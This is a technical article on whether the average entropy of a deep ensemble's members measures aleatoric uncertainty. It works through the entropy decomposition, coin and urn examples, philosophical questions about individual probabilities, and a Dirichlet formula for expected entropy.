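# Mean Member Entropy in Deep Ensembles as an Estimate of Aleatoric Uncertainty

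## Entropy, beliefs about probabilities, and the ensemble average

Machine-learning researchers compute mean member entropy from a deep ensemble, a group of neural networks that learn the same classification task from the same data. For a given input, each network outputs a probability for every possible label. The researchers calculate the entropy of each network's output, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, and average it over the networks. They usually interpret the result as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, the part of a classifier's uncertainty that comes from noise in the data. The rest, epistemic uncertainty, comes from what the classifier has not learned.

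Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, gave the definitions that many later papers repeat. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise inherent in the observations, such as sensor noise, and collecting more data does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about which model generated the data, and enough data would remove it. For example, a classifier's prediction of whether a thyroid nodule is malignant may be uncertain because experts would disagree about the image, or because similar images were rare in the training set. More training images would reduce the uncertainty only in the second case.

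### Entropy and beliefs

Fix one input x, say a single ultrasound image, and a finite set of labels. A conditional label distribution is a list of probabilities θ = (θ₁, θ₂, …), one for each label, that add up to 1. "Conditional" means that the probabilities apply to this particular x. The Shannon entropy of the distribution, in bits, is

H(θ) = −Σₖ θₖ log₂ θₖ

With two labels, the distribution is like a coin toss, and the probability of the first label describes it fully. A fair coin has entropy H(0.5) = 1 bit, the maximum for two labels. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has H(0.9) = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits, and one that always lands heads has entropy 0. Entropy changes slowly near a probability of 0.5 and quickly near 0 and 1. H(0.6) is still 0.971 bits, but entropy falls from 0.469 to 0.081 bits as the probability rises from 0.9 to 0.99. With K labels the maximum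 is log₂ K bits, so four labels allow up to 2 bits. Some papers use natural logarithms, which only multiplies every value by 0.693.

A learner rarely knows θ, but it can have a belief about θ in the form of a probability distribution over candidate label distributions, with more weight on those it finds more plausible. This is also called a second-order distribution. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) write it as Q and treat its concentration as a sign of how much the learner knows. A learner that has never seen a certain coin tossed might spread Q evenly over every bias from 0 to 1. After a thousand tosses, Q would concentrate around the observed frequency of heads.

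The standard way to form a belief is Bayesian inference. The learner starts with a prior distribution over a model's parameters (in a neural network, its weights) and updates it on the training data to get a posterior distribution. Each setting of the weights produces a label distribution for x, so the posterior over weights determines a belief over label distributions. Some networks instead output the parameters of a belief directly, such as those of a Dirichlet distribution, a common family of distributions over lists of probabilities.

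### Splitting the entropy

Write E for the average over the belief. A learner who has to state a single probability for each label will average the candidates, which gives the mean distribution p̄ = E(θ). Two entropies are now available, depending on whether one averages before or after taking the entropy. The entropy of the mean is H(p̄). The expected entropy is E(H(θ)), which information theorists call the conditional entropy. They are linked by an identity:

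H(p̄) = E(H(θ)) + E(KL(θ ‖ p̄))

entropy of the mean = expected entropy + disagreement term

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another: KL(θ ‖ p̄) = Σₖ θₖ log₂(θₖ / p̄ₖ). To prove the identity, split the logarithm to write the divergence as −H(θ) − Σₖ θₖ log₂ p̄ₖ. Averaging over the belief replaces θₖ with p̄ₖ in the last term, which becomes H(p̄), and rearranging gives the identity. A divergence is never negative, so the expected entropy never exceeds the entropy of the mean, and the two are equal only when the belief puts all its weight on one candidate. The disagreement term is also the mutual information between the label and the candidate distribution, which is the average amount of information that learning one provides about the other.

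Three beliefs about a coin show how the parts move.

| Belief about the probability of heads | Entropy of the mean | Expected entropy | Disagreement term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Every value from 0 to 1 equally likely | 1 bit | 0.721 bits | 0.279 bits |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

All three learners would bet on the next toss at even odds, and the entropy of the mean is the same for each. The learner in the top row thinks the toss itself is random. The one in the bottom row is sure the coin has two identical faces but does not know which face they show.

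In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) took the entropy of the full prediction as the total uncertainty, since it includes every source of doubt about the outcome. If the network's weights were fixed, there would be no doubt about the model, and any remaining entropy could come only from noise. Because the right weights are unknown, they averaged this remaining entropy over the posterior and used the average to measure the aleatoric part. Subtracting it from the total leaves the mutual information between the outcome and the weights, which they used to measure the epistemic part, because more data will typically shrink the posterior and reduce this information.

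In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention, not an intrinsic property of the data. The same variability can count as aleatoric under one choice of model and input features and as epistemic under another.

### Where the formula came from

The identity is textbook information theory. It was first used in machine learning to choose which examples to pay someone to label. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) wanted the example whose label would most reduce the entropy of the posterior over a model's parameters. This reduction is hard to compute directly because the parameters are numerous, or even infinite in number, and the posterior must be updated for every candidate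 example and every label it might receive. Because mutual information is symmetric, they could instead compute it from entropies of the label, as the entropy of the mean prediction minus the expected entropy. Their method, Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), picks inputs on which the averaged prediction is uncertain but individual parameter settings give confident predictions.

This active learning scheme subtracts the expected entropy, which an older method, maximum entropy sampling, ignored. Ignoring it does no harm in regression problems where the noise is equal everywhere. In classification, the noise varies from input to input, and Houlsby and colleagues pointed to demonstrations in which the older method kept querying points near the decision boundary or in noisy regions, where another label adds little information. Subtracting the expected entropy steers the search away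 from such points. For this, the expected entropy has to help rank the candidates sensibly, but active learning does not directly depend on whether its value in bits matches the noise at any given input.

Kendall and Gal introduced the terms aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to deep learning, and used an average closely related to mean member entropy. Their regression models, which estimated depth from images, predicted a noise variance alongside each value. They ran the network repeatedly with randomly chosen units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout) and averaged the predicted variances over the runs. For classification, they took the entropy of the averaged prediction.

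Depeweg and colleagues then attached the two names to the two terms of the entropy identity. Their setting was quite different from today's use, since they worked with regression, where outcomes are continuous, and with Bayesian networks that had an extra random input to represent complicated noise. On a toy problem with 750 points and noise that varied along the x-axis, the epistemic term was high where data were scarce, as it should be. Choosing new training points by that term instead of by total entropy gave clearly better predictions on two of three toy problems and about equal ones on the third. These results support using the epistemic term to find where data are missing, but they are only indirect evidence about the accuracy of the aleatoric term.

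### From a belief to an ensemble

Exact posteriors are out of reach for large networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, offered a cheaper route to uncertainty estimates, and described it as non-Bayesian. The recipe is short:

1. Choose one network architecture and make M copies, called members, each with its own random initial weights.
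2. Train every member independently on the whole training set, presenting the examples to each in a different random order.
3. Use a proper scoring rule as the training objective, meaning a score whose expected value is best when the predicted distribution equals the true one. The usual cross-entropy loss qualifies.
4. For a new input, average the members' predicted probabilities.

An optional step trains the members on slightly perturbed inputs as well. Older ensemble methods gave each member a different random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their networks worse, and that random starting weights and random ordering of the data produced enough variety. They recommended M = 5. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a single network mislabelled 22.2% of test images, five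 networks together 19.1%, and ten 18.7%, so most of the gain came from the first five networks.

To judge uncertainty they used the entropy of the averaged prediction, along with a disagreement score that added up each member's divergence from the average. Divided by M, that score is exactly the disagreement term above. The remaining piece, the average of the members' own entropies, comes from carrying the Bayesian identity over to the ensemble. If pₘ is the label distribution that member m predicts for x, and p̄ = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ is the average prediction, the three formulas are:

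entropy of the mean = H(p̄)

mean member entropy = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

disagreement term = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) = (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄)

The Bayesian expected entropy averages H(θ) over every candidate label distribution, weighted by the learner's belief. The mean member entropy instead averages H(pₘ) over M trained networks, each with weight 1/M. The identity still holds, because it is true for any M distributions regardless of where they came from, but its terms may not keep their Bayesian meaning.

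Wimmer and colleagues present the replacement as Monte Carlo integration, which estimates an average from random samples. If the members' predictions were independent draws from Q, their average entropy would converge to the expected entropy as M grew, by the law of large numbers. But training takes a lot of compute, so M is usually between five and ten. Wimmer and colleagues call the approximation rather coarse at that size and expect it to miss parts of the belief that have low probability. It also assumes that trained networks can be treated as draws from a belief, which is open to dispute.

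Researchers still use the formula regularly. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compute it with ten members in *probly*, a software library and benchmark for uncertainty methods, and apply the same decomposition to several other methods that produce a set of predictions. They describe deep ensembles as "non-Bayesian in spirit" and note that researchers typically interpret the members as posterior samples anyway. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, McAfee and Barnes (2025) use the formula in climate science. Their networks take three months of ocean data and predict which of four phases the El Niño cycle will be in over the following two years. They report the average entropy of 100 networks as the aleatoric uncertainty of each forecast, and repeat their main analyses with ensembles of ten. *JUCAL* (2026), a method for calibrating ensembles, also bases its aleatoric measure on the members'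 predictions, and this measure is highest when every member gives all labels equal probability.

In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), five networks each estimate the probability that a nodule is malignant, and the disagreement term helps decide which images the program should hand back to a doctor. The study treats that term as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty and does not claim to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty completely.

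### Two networks that disagree

Suppose an ensemble has two members and the task has two labels. For some input, one member predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other predicts (0.1, 0.9).

Each prediction has an entropy of 0.469 bits, because entropy depends on the probabilities and not on which label each belongs to, so the mean member entropy is also 0.469 bits. The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. The disagreement term is the difference, 0.531 bits. The divergence formula gives the same figure, since each member's divergence from the average is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.531 bits.

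If both members had predicted (0.5, 0.5), the ensemble's forecast and its total of 1 bit would have been the same, but the whole bit would have counted as aleatoric. If both had predicted (0.9, 0.1), the mean member entropy would again have been 0.469 bits, even though the members agreed completely. We therefore cannot tell from mean member entropy alone whether two networks agree or contradict each other.

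Under the standard reading, 0.469 bits of the contradictory pair's uncertainty come from noise in the data and 0.531 bits from ignorance. But the two members cannot both be right about this input, and the ensemble's forecast, an even split, has an entropy of 1 bit. This leaves open what the 0.469 bits estimate.

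## What the true noise is when each input has one label distribution

Before asking whether 0.469 bits is a good estimate, we need a definition of the quantity it should estimate. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, start from the usual assumption that some unknown process P generates inputs and labels together. P then determines a conditional label distribution for every input x:

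p(y | x) = p(x, y) / p(x)

Someone who knew P completely would still be unsure of the next label, unless the label distribution at x put all its weight on one label. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call this remaining uncertainty aleatoric. If θ* denotes the true label distribution at x, the true noise, also called the true aleatoric uncertainty, is its entropy, H(θ*).

Each input x has only one true label distribution θ*, so its true noise is a single number, the entropy of θ*. The candidates in the belief Q are guesses about θ*, and at most one of them is right. Wimmer and colleagues describe Q as the learner's subjective belief about a supposedly objective truth. The expected entropy averages over the learner's guesses, even though θ* does not vary for a given x.

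A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has a true noise of 0.469 bits. A learner who starts by treating every bias as equally likely has an expected entropy of 0.721 bits. Bayesian updating lowers this to 0.595 bits after nine heads and one tail, and to 0.486 bits after 90 heads and 10 tails, although the coin itself hasn't changed.

Recent papers use "aleatoric" for both quantities. *Position* (2025), which criticises methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty, ties aleatoric uncertainty to the true conditional distribution, without averaging. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) defines it as the loss a learner should still expect if it knew the truth before predicting, averaged over the possible truths only because the actual one is unknown.

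### A bag of coins

A bag holds trick coins, half of which always land heads and half always tails. For each toss, someone draws a coin at random, tosses it and puts it back. The learner sees only the result, so the input is just "a toss from this bag". Heads comes up half the time, so θ* is (0.5, 0.5) and the true noise is 1 bit.

Now suppose every coin has a serial number, and the input includes it. Coin 17 always lands the same way, so its true noise is 0 bits, even if the learner has never seen it tossed. Adding the serial number changes the description of the input but not the coins or the tosses.

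Q should hold only the learner's doubt about p(y | x). When tosses are anonymous, the variety of coins in the bag is a fact about the world and belongs inside p(y | x). A learner who knows how the bag was filled has no doubt about the label distribution and should put all of Q on (0.5, 0.5), which gives an expected entropy of 1 bit. It is easy to confuse the even mix of coins with a belief split evenly between "always heads" and "always tails", which has an expected entropy of 0 bits. That belief is wrong for anonymous tosses, but it is reasonable for a specific coin that has not yet been tossed, such as coin 17, and 0 bits is then the right answer.

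The same reasoning works for any extra feature c. The label distribution without the feature is an average of the distributions with it:

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) p(y | x, c)

The entropy identity from the previous section applies to a real population of coins as well as to a belief. The noise without the feature equals the average noise with it plus the information the feature gives about the label. An extra feature therefore cannot raise the average noise, although it can raise the noise for a particular input. Suppose a bag holds nine coins that always land heads and one fair coin. If we toss a randomly drawn coin without knowing which kind it is, it lands heads 95% of the time and the noise is 0.286 bits. Identifying the coin lowers the average noise to 0.1 bits, but the noise is 1 bit when the fair coin is drawn.

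Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes that overlap when we measure one feature and separate when we add a second. They note that the extra feature also tends to raise epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. For instance, a learner given the coins' serial numbers has to see every coin tossed once, whereas a learner without them has to estimate only a single probability.

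Sometimes the learner can change its input. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, from ICLR Blogposts, considers a chatbot that can ask a follow-up question before it answers. Some uncertainty about the right answer is irreducible given the conversation so far, but asking one more question might remove it. If we define the noise as H(θ*), each stage of the conversation is a different input with its own noise.

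### Three quantities under one name

Even with the input fixed, researchers may have different quantities in mind when they speak of aleatoric uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, find that the literature runs together:

- the entropy of the process that generates the training data
- the entropy of the process that generates the data for evaluating the model
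- the entropy of the model's own prediction after unlimited training data.

Bickford Smith and colleagues trace part of the confusion to Kendall and Gal's widely repeated definitions of aleatoric uncertainty. One, "noise inherent in the observations", describes data, while the other, "uncertainty that more data would not remove", describes what happens to a model. Bickford Smith and colleagues treat the expected entropy as only an estimator, which can be highly inaccurate.

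For a single label at x, the three quantities are equal if the training and evaluation labels both come from θ*, the model can represent θ*, and learning converges to it. According to Bickford Smith and colleagues, the model's limit doesn't depend on how the data were gathered if the Bayesian model is well specified (it contains the truth), the updating is exact, and the training inputs densely cover the input space. They call these conditions very strict. A misspecified model or an error in updating can make the limit depend on data collection.

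The trick coins show how the quantities can differ. In this version, the coins that always land heads are red, the others are blue, and the input includes the colour. A model that ignores colour has to give every coin the same probability of heads, and with unlimited data that probability will be the overall frequency of heads in its training set. The table gives the three entropies for a red coin.

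| Situation | Training labels | Evaluation labels | Prediction after unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses colour | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Model ignores colour; half the training coins are red | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Model ignores colour; nine in ten training coins are red | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.469 bits |
| Model uses colour; one training label in ten is wrong | 0.469 bits | 0 bits | 0.469 bits |

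When the model ignores colour, its final entropy depends on which coins someone chose to toss. A Bayesian learner limited to such models would become certain of its answer as it saw more data. With equal numbers of red and blue coins, its disagreement term would shrink to 0 and its expected entropy would approach 1 bit, even though each coin's noise is 0.

Researchers disagree about whether this leftover bit is aleatoric or epistemic. According to ICLR Blogposts, some call it aleatoric because no amount of data removes it while the model class stays the same, and others call it epistemic because a better model class would remove it. If the target is H(θ*), the second group is right, since the red coin has no noise. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call the leftover part model uncertainty and think one can safely neglect it for very flexible methods such as neural networks. A network can plausibly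 represent the right function, but training may still fail to find it.

The wrong labels in the last row raise a different problem, because how the coin lands and what the training record will show are two different labels, each with its own distribution. A model trained on the record can learn the distribution of recorded labels perfectly and still give the wrong noise for how the coin lands. We therefore have to specify both the label and the input features to define the true noise.

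### Whether a single case has a true distribution

So far we have assumed that θ* exists. This is easy to accept for a bag of coins but harder for one patient's thyroid nodule. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) similarly accepts true distributions as a useful idealisation for gambling devices and pseudo-random number generators, but argues against assuming them in social settings.

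A milder doubt comes from engineering. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) classify an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and as aleatory otherwise. The split thus depends on the model, as Gillis and Trappenberg also warn. A National Academies review of methods for assessing earthquake hazards described this dependence as undesirable and questioned whether such studies need the split.

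Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen see a practical use for distinguishing aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, because epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on each other. If someone draws a coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails and tosses it twice, the chance of getting heads both times is 1/2. If they draw a new coin for each toss, the chance is 1/4. An engineer who treats a shared unknown as independent noise in each component could badly underestimate the chance that many components fail together.

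On their view, we can still ask how close an average entropy comes to H(θ*) once we have fixed the features and the label. But we cannot speak of "the noise in this nodule" without saying what the input includes. Unlike H(θ*), their criterion depends on the modeller's plans. If a modeller intends to buy a machine that reads serial numbers, the uncertainty about anonymous tosses becomes epistemic in their sense, but the noise given the current input is still 1 bit until the machine arrives.

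Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, goes further and asks whether individual probabilities exist at all. One of his examples is the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next twelve months. We could use the death rate among people who match Sam in age, sex and smoking habits. Matching on alcohol intake and exercise as well would give another rate, and the data don't determine which details to include. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Dawid sees no reason why the rate should settle down as we add detail, and little evidence that it does. The matching group also shrinks, until only Sam is left. A classifier of ultrasound images starts with groups of one, since each exact image will probably occur only once.

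Dawid then takes the opposite approach, starting with a forecast for each individual and comparing the forecasts with what happens. Suppose the forecasts use only a certain body of information and match the observed frequencies in every subgroup we could pick out with that information. Any two sets of forecasts that pass this test must eventually agree. This comes close to giving each person a correct probability, but the correct values depend on the information used, and there is no general recipe for finding them. We could also change any finite number of forecasts without failing the test. The test therefore doesn't determine any single person's probability, and Dawid writes that "there are no such things" as objective individual risks.

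Non-zero noise still has a meaning, even in a deterministic world. Dawid allows probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 whenever we don't know everything that determines the outcome. Someone with microscopic knowledge of the thumb, the coin and the air might be able to predict a toss, but a forecast of one half can still be correct for someone without that knowledge. However, we can no longer guarantee that each input has a definite H(θ*). Noise averaged over many inputs is better defined, because changing a few forecasts barely affects it.

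### The subjectivist reading

For a subjectivist, a probability expresses the odds at which a particular person would bet, given what that person knows. Unknown probabilities do not exist on this view, so there is no θ* for the learner to be unsure about. The expected entropy would then describe only a belief, so we could not call it an accurate or inaccurate estimate of noise.

A theorem by Bruno de Finetti, which Dawid explains, restores a target in some cases. Suppose you expect a long series of coin tosses and assign the same probability to any two equally long sequences with the same number of heads. You must then believe that the frequency of heads will settle at some limit. If you learned the limit, you would treat the tosses as independent, each with that probability of heads. A subjectivist can then read Q as a belief about the limiting frequency, and the expected entropy as the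 average entropy of that frequency under Q. This requires imagining a suitable series of repetitions, which is easy for a coin but difficult for a patient who either has cancer or does not.

Even then, the limiting frequency may not have existed from the start. Dawid describes an urn with one red and one green ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The order of the colours does not matter in the sense above, and the long-run share of red is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who sees only the colours would bet exactly as they would on a coin whose bias they know nothing about, and their expected entropy is 0.721 bits in both cases. For the coin, that figure is a guess about a fixed bias, but for the urn, the first draw is an even chance with 1 bit of noise, and the long-run share does not exist yet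 because the draws themselves create it. We cannot tell from the outcomes alone, however many we collect, which of the two we are watching.

Subjectivism doesn't avoid the reference class problem either. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* discusses a doctor who thinks a patient has a 10% chance of a stroke within five years. Even if the 10% is only the doctor's degree of belief, the doctor still has to decide which facts about other patients should shape it.

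### What disagreement between annotators measures

We can get a label distribution for a single image by asking several people to label it. If ten doctors look at a nodule and seven call it malignant, the answer of a randomly chosen doctor of the ten has the distribution (0.7, 0.3), with an entropy of 0.881 bits. The 0.7 is a proportion of a finite group, which Dawid calls an enumerative probability. Even someone who denies that individual cases have objective risks can accept it.

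But the share of doctors who call the nodule malignant is not the probability that it is malignant. Seven doctors in ten might be fooled by a type of nodule that is nearly always harmless. People make a similar mistake about weather forecasts. Dawid cites a survey in which several pedestrians in New York and Berlin took a 30% chance of rain to mean that three meteorologists in ten expected rain. Forecasters mean that when conditions are like today's, it rains the next day three times in ten.

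The ten doctors are like the bag of coins. If each doctor would always give the same answer about this image, adding the doctor's name to the input would reduce the noise from 0.881 bits to 0. If some would change their minds on a second look, part of the noise would remain. Annotators can therefore disagree both because people differ and because each person is inconsistent, and one answer from each doctor isn't enough to separate the two. The entropy of the doctors' answers is the true noise for a network trained on answers from randomly chosen doctors, but not for one trained on biopsy results, which are a different label.

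## Why expected entropy is a best guess of the true noise

A learner that does not know the true label distribution θ* cannot calculate its entropy, but it may still have to estimate the noise. Wimmer and colleagues describe the expected entropy as the learner's "(current) best guess of the true AU", where AU stands for aleatoric uncertainty, although they doubt that we can learn much about the truth from it. The guess is best in the sense that no other number has a smaller expected squared error under the learner's own belief.

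### The argument and its proof

The argument has four premises:

1. The input has one true label distribution θ*, and the learner wants to estimate its entropy, H(θ*).
2. The belief Q is the learner's real state of knowledge about θ*, so the learner would use Q to bet on where θ* lies.
3. Reporting the number a costs (a − H(θ*))². An error of 0.2 bits is therefore four times as bad as an error of 0.1 bits.
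4. The learner should report the number with the lowest expected cost under Q.

It follows that the learner should report the expected entropy. To see why, write μ for E(H(θ)). For any report a,

E[(a − H(θ))²] = (a − μ)² + E[(H(θ) − μ)²]

This follows from writing a − H(θ) as (a − μ) + (μ − H(θ)) and expanding the square. The cross term is 2(a − μ) times the average of μ − H(θ), which is 0 because μ is the average of H(θ). The last term on the right is the variance of the entropy under the belief, which the report does not affect. The other term, (a − μ)², is smallest when a = μ.

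The proof uses no special property of entropy, so it works for any unknown quantity. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* gives the general result as Proposition 1, which it credits to James Berger's textbook on decision theory, and applies it to noise in Proposition 3. The target in Proposition 3 is the entropy of the distribution that supplies the evaluation labels, assuming the model is meant to approximate that distribution.

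Proposition 3 also covers measures of noise other than entropy. Each loss function has its own measure, the lowest expected loss that someone who knew θ* could achieve. For log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability a forecaster gives to the label that occurs, this is the entropy. For squared loss on a numerical outcome, it is the variance. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, define aleatoric uncertainty as the average of this lowest loss over the belief. Bickford Smith and colleagues call this average an estimate, whereas Wizgall and colleagues treat it as the quantity itself, although they also describe it as the expected value of an unknown irreducible risk.

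The second premise is important because the learner's own belief determines which report is best. If Q is badly wrong, the expected entropy can be far from H(θ*) even though it is still the best guess by this standard.

The expected error is also a real long-run average if θ* is drawn at random from the learner's prior. Wizgall and colleagues create this situation for regression by drawing a function from a chosen prior, using it to generate noisy training data, and then updating the same prior on those data. To the learner, the true function is then one more draw from the posterior. A learner with a different prior, a wrong noise model or an approximate update would generally reach a different posterior, so its expected error would no longer be guaranteed to match the long-run average.

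We can't avoid priors by looking for the estimator that does best for the actual θ*, as Wolpert and Wolf (1995) explain in *Estimating Functions of Probability Distributions from a Finite Set of Samples*. For any fixed truth, the estimator with the smallest error ignores the data and always gives the right answer, which nobody can do without already knowing it. They therefore average the error over possible truths, weighted by a prior, and over the data that each truth might produce. The posterior mean minimizes this average error, and for entropy the posterior mean is the expected entropy.

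### Other ways to measure error

Squared error is a convenient choice of loss, but nothing about noise requires it. If the loss is absolute error instead, the best guess is the median of H(θ) under the belief.

Suppose a learner thinks every bias of a coin from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The bias then has a 50% chance of being between 0.25 and 0.75, where the entropy is above H(0.25) = 0.811 bits. The median entropy is therefore 0.811 bits, while the expected entropy is 0.721 bits. The table compares both values with the entropy of the mean.

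| Report | Value | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected entropy | 0.721 bits | 0.073 | 0.226 bits |
| Median entropy | 0.811 bits | 0.081 | 0.217 bits |
| Entropy of the mean | 1 bit | 0.151 | 0.279 bits |

The expected entropy has the lowest squared error and the median has the lowest absolute error, both by small margins. The entropy of the mean has the highest error on both measures. It is 1 bit here, the maximum for two labels, so it can never be too low, and its expected absolute error equals the disagreement term, 0.279 bits.

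The same belief gives different best guesses under other measures of error, so we have to say which measure we are using. If underestimating the noise is three times as bad as overestimating it by the same amount, the best guess is the value that the entropy has a 75% chance of falling below, which is 0.954 bits. If the learner only wants the most probable value, the best guess is 1 bit, because entropy changes little near a fair coin and many biases therefore have an entropy close to the maximum.

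The table also shows how uncertain the best guess is. An expected squared error of 0.073 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.27 bits, which is large for a quantity between 0 and 1. Wolpert and Wolf derive formulas for the average entropy and the average squared entropy, so a learner can calculate this standard deviation and report it with the estimate.

### The entropy of the best-guess distribution

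Taking the entropy of the mean distribution p̄ seems to be a simpler way to estimate the noise, since p̄ is the best guess of θ* under squared error.

Entropy is not a linear function of the probabilities, just as the area of a square is not a linear function of its side. If the side is equally likely to be 1 metre or 3 metres, the area is equally likely to be 1 or 9 square metres, so the best guess of the area is 5. Squaring the best guess of the side, 2 metres, gives only 4, because the graph of the square function bends upwards. The graph of entropy bends downwards, so the entropy of the mean overestimates the noise. By the entropy identity, the excess is the disagreement term.

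Wolpert and Wolf point out that the best guesses of the individual probabilities do not determine the best guess of the entropy. For example, the three beliefs about a coin described earlier share the mean (0.5, 0.5) but have expected entropies of 1, 0.721 and 0 bits.

This causes difficulties with models that output only the averaged prediction. Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, study TabPFN, a neural network that reads a table of labelled examples and predicts the label of a new row. Its designers trained it on a huge variety of artificial datasets, so that its output approximates the mean prediction of a Bayesian learner. We can compute the entropy of that output, but the belief behind it stays hidden. Fortini and colleagues recover an approximate belief by adding the examples one at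 a time and watching how the prediction moves. For a coin, let Δₖ be the change in the predicted probability of heads at toss k. After n tosses, the variance of the belief about the bias is roughly

(1/n²) Σₖ k² Δₖ²

The more a learner's prediction still changes late in the sequence, the wider its belief. Given the mean prediction and the variance, one can approximate the belief by a bell curve and average the entropy over it.

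The entropy of the mean is the best guess of something else. Suppose the learner announces p̄ as its forecast and then pays the log loss. If the true distribution is θ*, its expected loss is

−Σₖ θ*ₖ log₂ p̄ₖ = H(θ*) + KL(θ* ‖ p̄)

The learner does not know θ*, so it averages over its belief. This replaces θ*ₖ with p̄ₖ on the left and gives H(p̄). The entropy of the mean is therefore the learner's best guess of its own expected log loss, which is Proposition 2 in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*.

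On the right-hand side, H(θ*) is the loss that a forecaster who knows θ* would still expect. The divergence is the extra loss from not knowing θ*, often called the regret. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) shows that the mutual information, our disagreement term, is the expected regret of a Bayesian learner under log loss. So each term in the entropy identity is a best guess of one part of the loss. The table gives these guesses for the uniform belief, and the actual values if the coin lands heads nine times in ten.

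| Term | What it estimates | Learner's guess | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the mean | Expected log loss of the forecast | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Expected entropy | True noise | 0.721 bits | 0.469 bits |
| Disagreement term | Regret | 0.279 bits | 0.531 bits |

The learner predicts its total loss exactly, because a forecast of even odds incurs a loss of 1 bit whether the coin lands heads or tails. But it attributes too much of this loss to noise and too little to its own ignorance. Scoring the forecasts would not reveal this mistake, since the total is correct.

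### A formula for Dirichlet beliefs

For many beliefs, the only practical way to find the expected entropy is to average over random samples, but Dirichlet beliefs are an exception. A Dirichlet distribution has one positive number αₖ for each label. If α₀ is their sum, the mean probability of label k is αₖ/α₀, and for a given mean, a larger α₀ makes the belief more concentrated. A Dirichlet distribution over two labels is called a Beta distribution, and Beta(1, 1) treats every bias as equally likely. Each observed label updates the belief by adding 1 to its αₖ, so a learner who starts from Beta(1, 1) and sees nine heads and one tail ends up with Beta(10, 2).

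The expected entropy, in natural-log units (nats), is

E(H(θ)) = ψ(α₀ + 1) − Σₖ (αₖ/α₀) ψ(αₖ + 1)

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Dividing by 0.693 converts the result to bits.

To derive the formula, we need the average of θₖ ln θₖ for each label. Multiplying a Dirichlet density by θₖ gives αₖ/α₀ times another Dirichlet density, in which αₖ, and therefore α₀, is larger by 1. The average of θₖ ln θₖ is therefore αₖ/α₀ times the average of ln θₖ under this new distribution. For any Dirichlet distribution, the average of ln θₖ is ψ(αₖ) − ψ(α₀), so under the new one it is ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1). Summing over the labels and changing the sign gives the formula.

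Wolpert and Wolf derived the formula for a flat prior and extended their results to Dirichlet priors in a companion paper. The version with digamma functions appears in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021). *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), a survey of networks that output the αₖ directly, uses the formula to measure their aleatoric uncertainty.

When every αₖ is a whole number, we can do the calculation by hand. Let S(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Then ψ(n + 1) equals S(n) minus a constant, and the constant cancels because the weights αₖ/α₀ add up to 1:

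E(H(θ)) = S(α₀) − Σₖ (αₖ/α₀) S(αₖ)

For Beta(1, 1), this is S(2) − S(1) = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 nats, or 0.721 bits. The next table starts from that prior.

| Tosses seen | Belief | Expected entropy in nats | In bits | Entropy of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 1) | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 0.721 | 1 bit |
| One head | Beta(2, 1) | 1.833 − 1.333 = 0.5 | 0.721 | 0.918 bits |
| Two heads | Beta(3, 1) | 2.083 − 1.625 = 0.458 | 0.661 | 0.811 bits |
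| One head, one tail | Beta(2, 2) | 2.083 − 1.5 = 0.583 | 0.842 | 1 bit |
| Nine heads, one tail | Beta(10, 2) | 3.103 − 2.691 = 0.412 | 0.595 | 0.650 bits |

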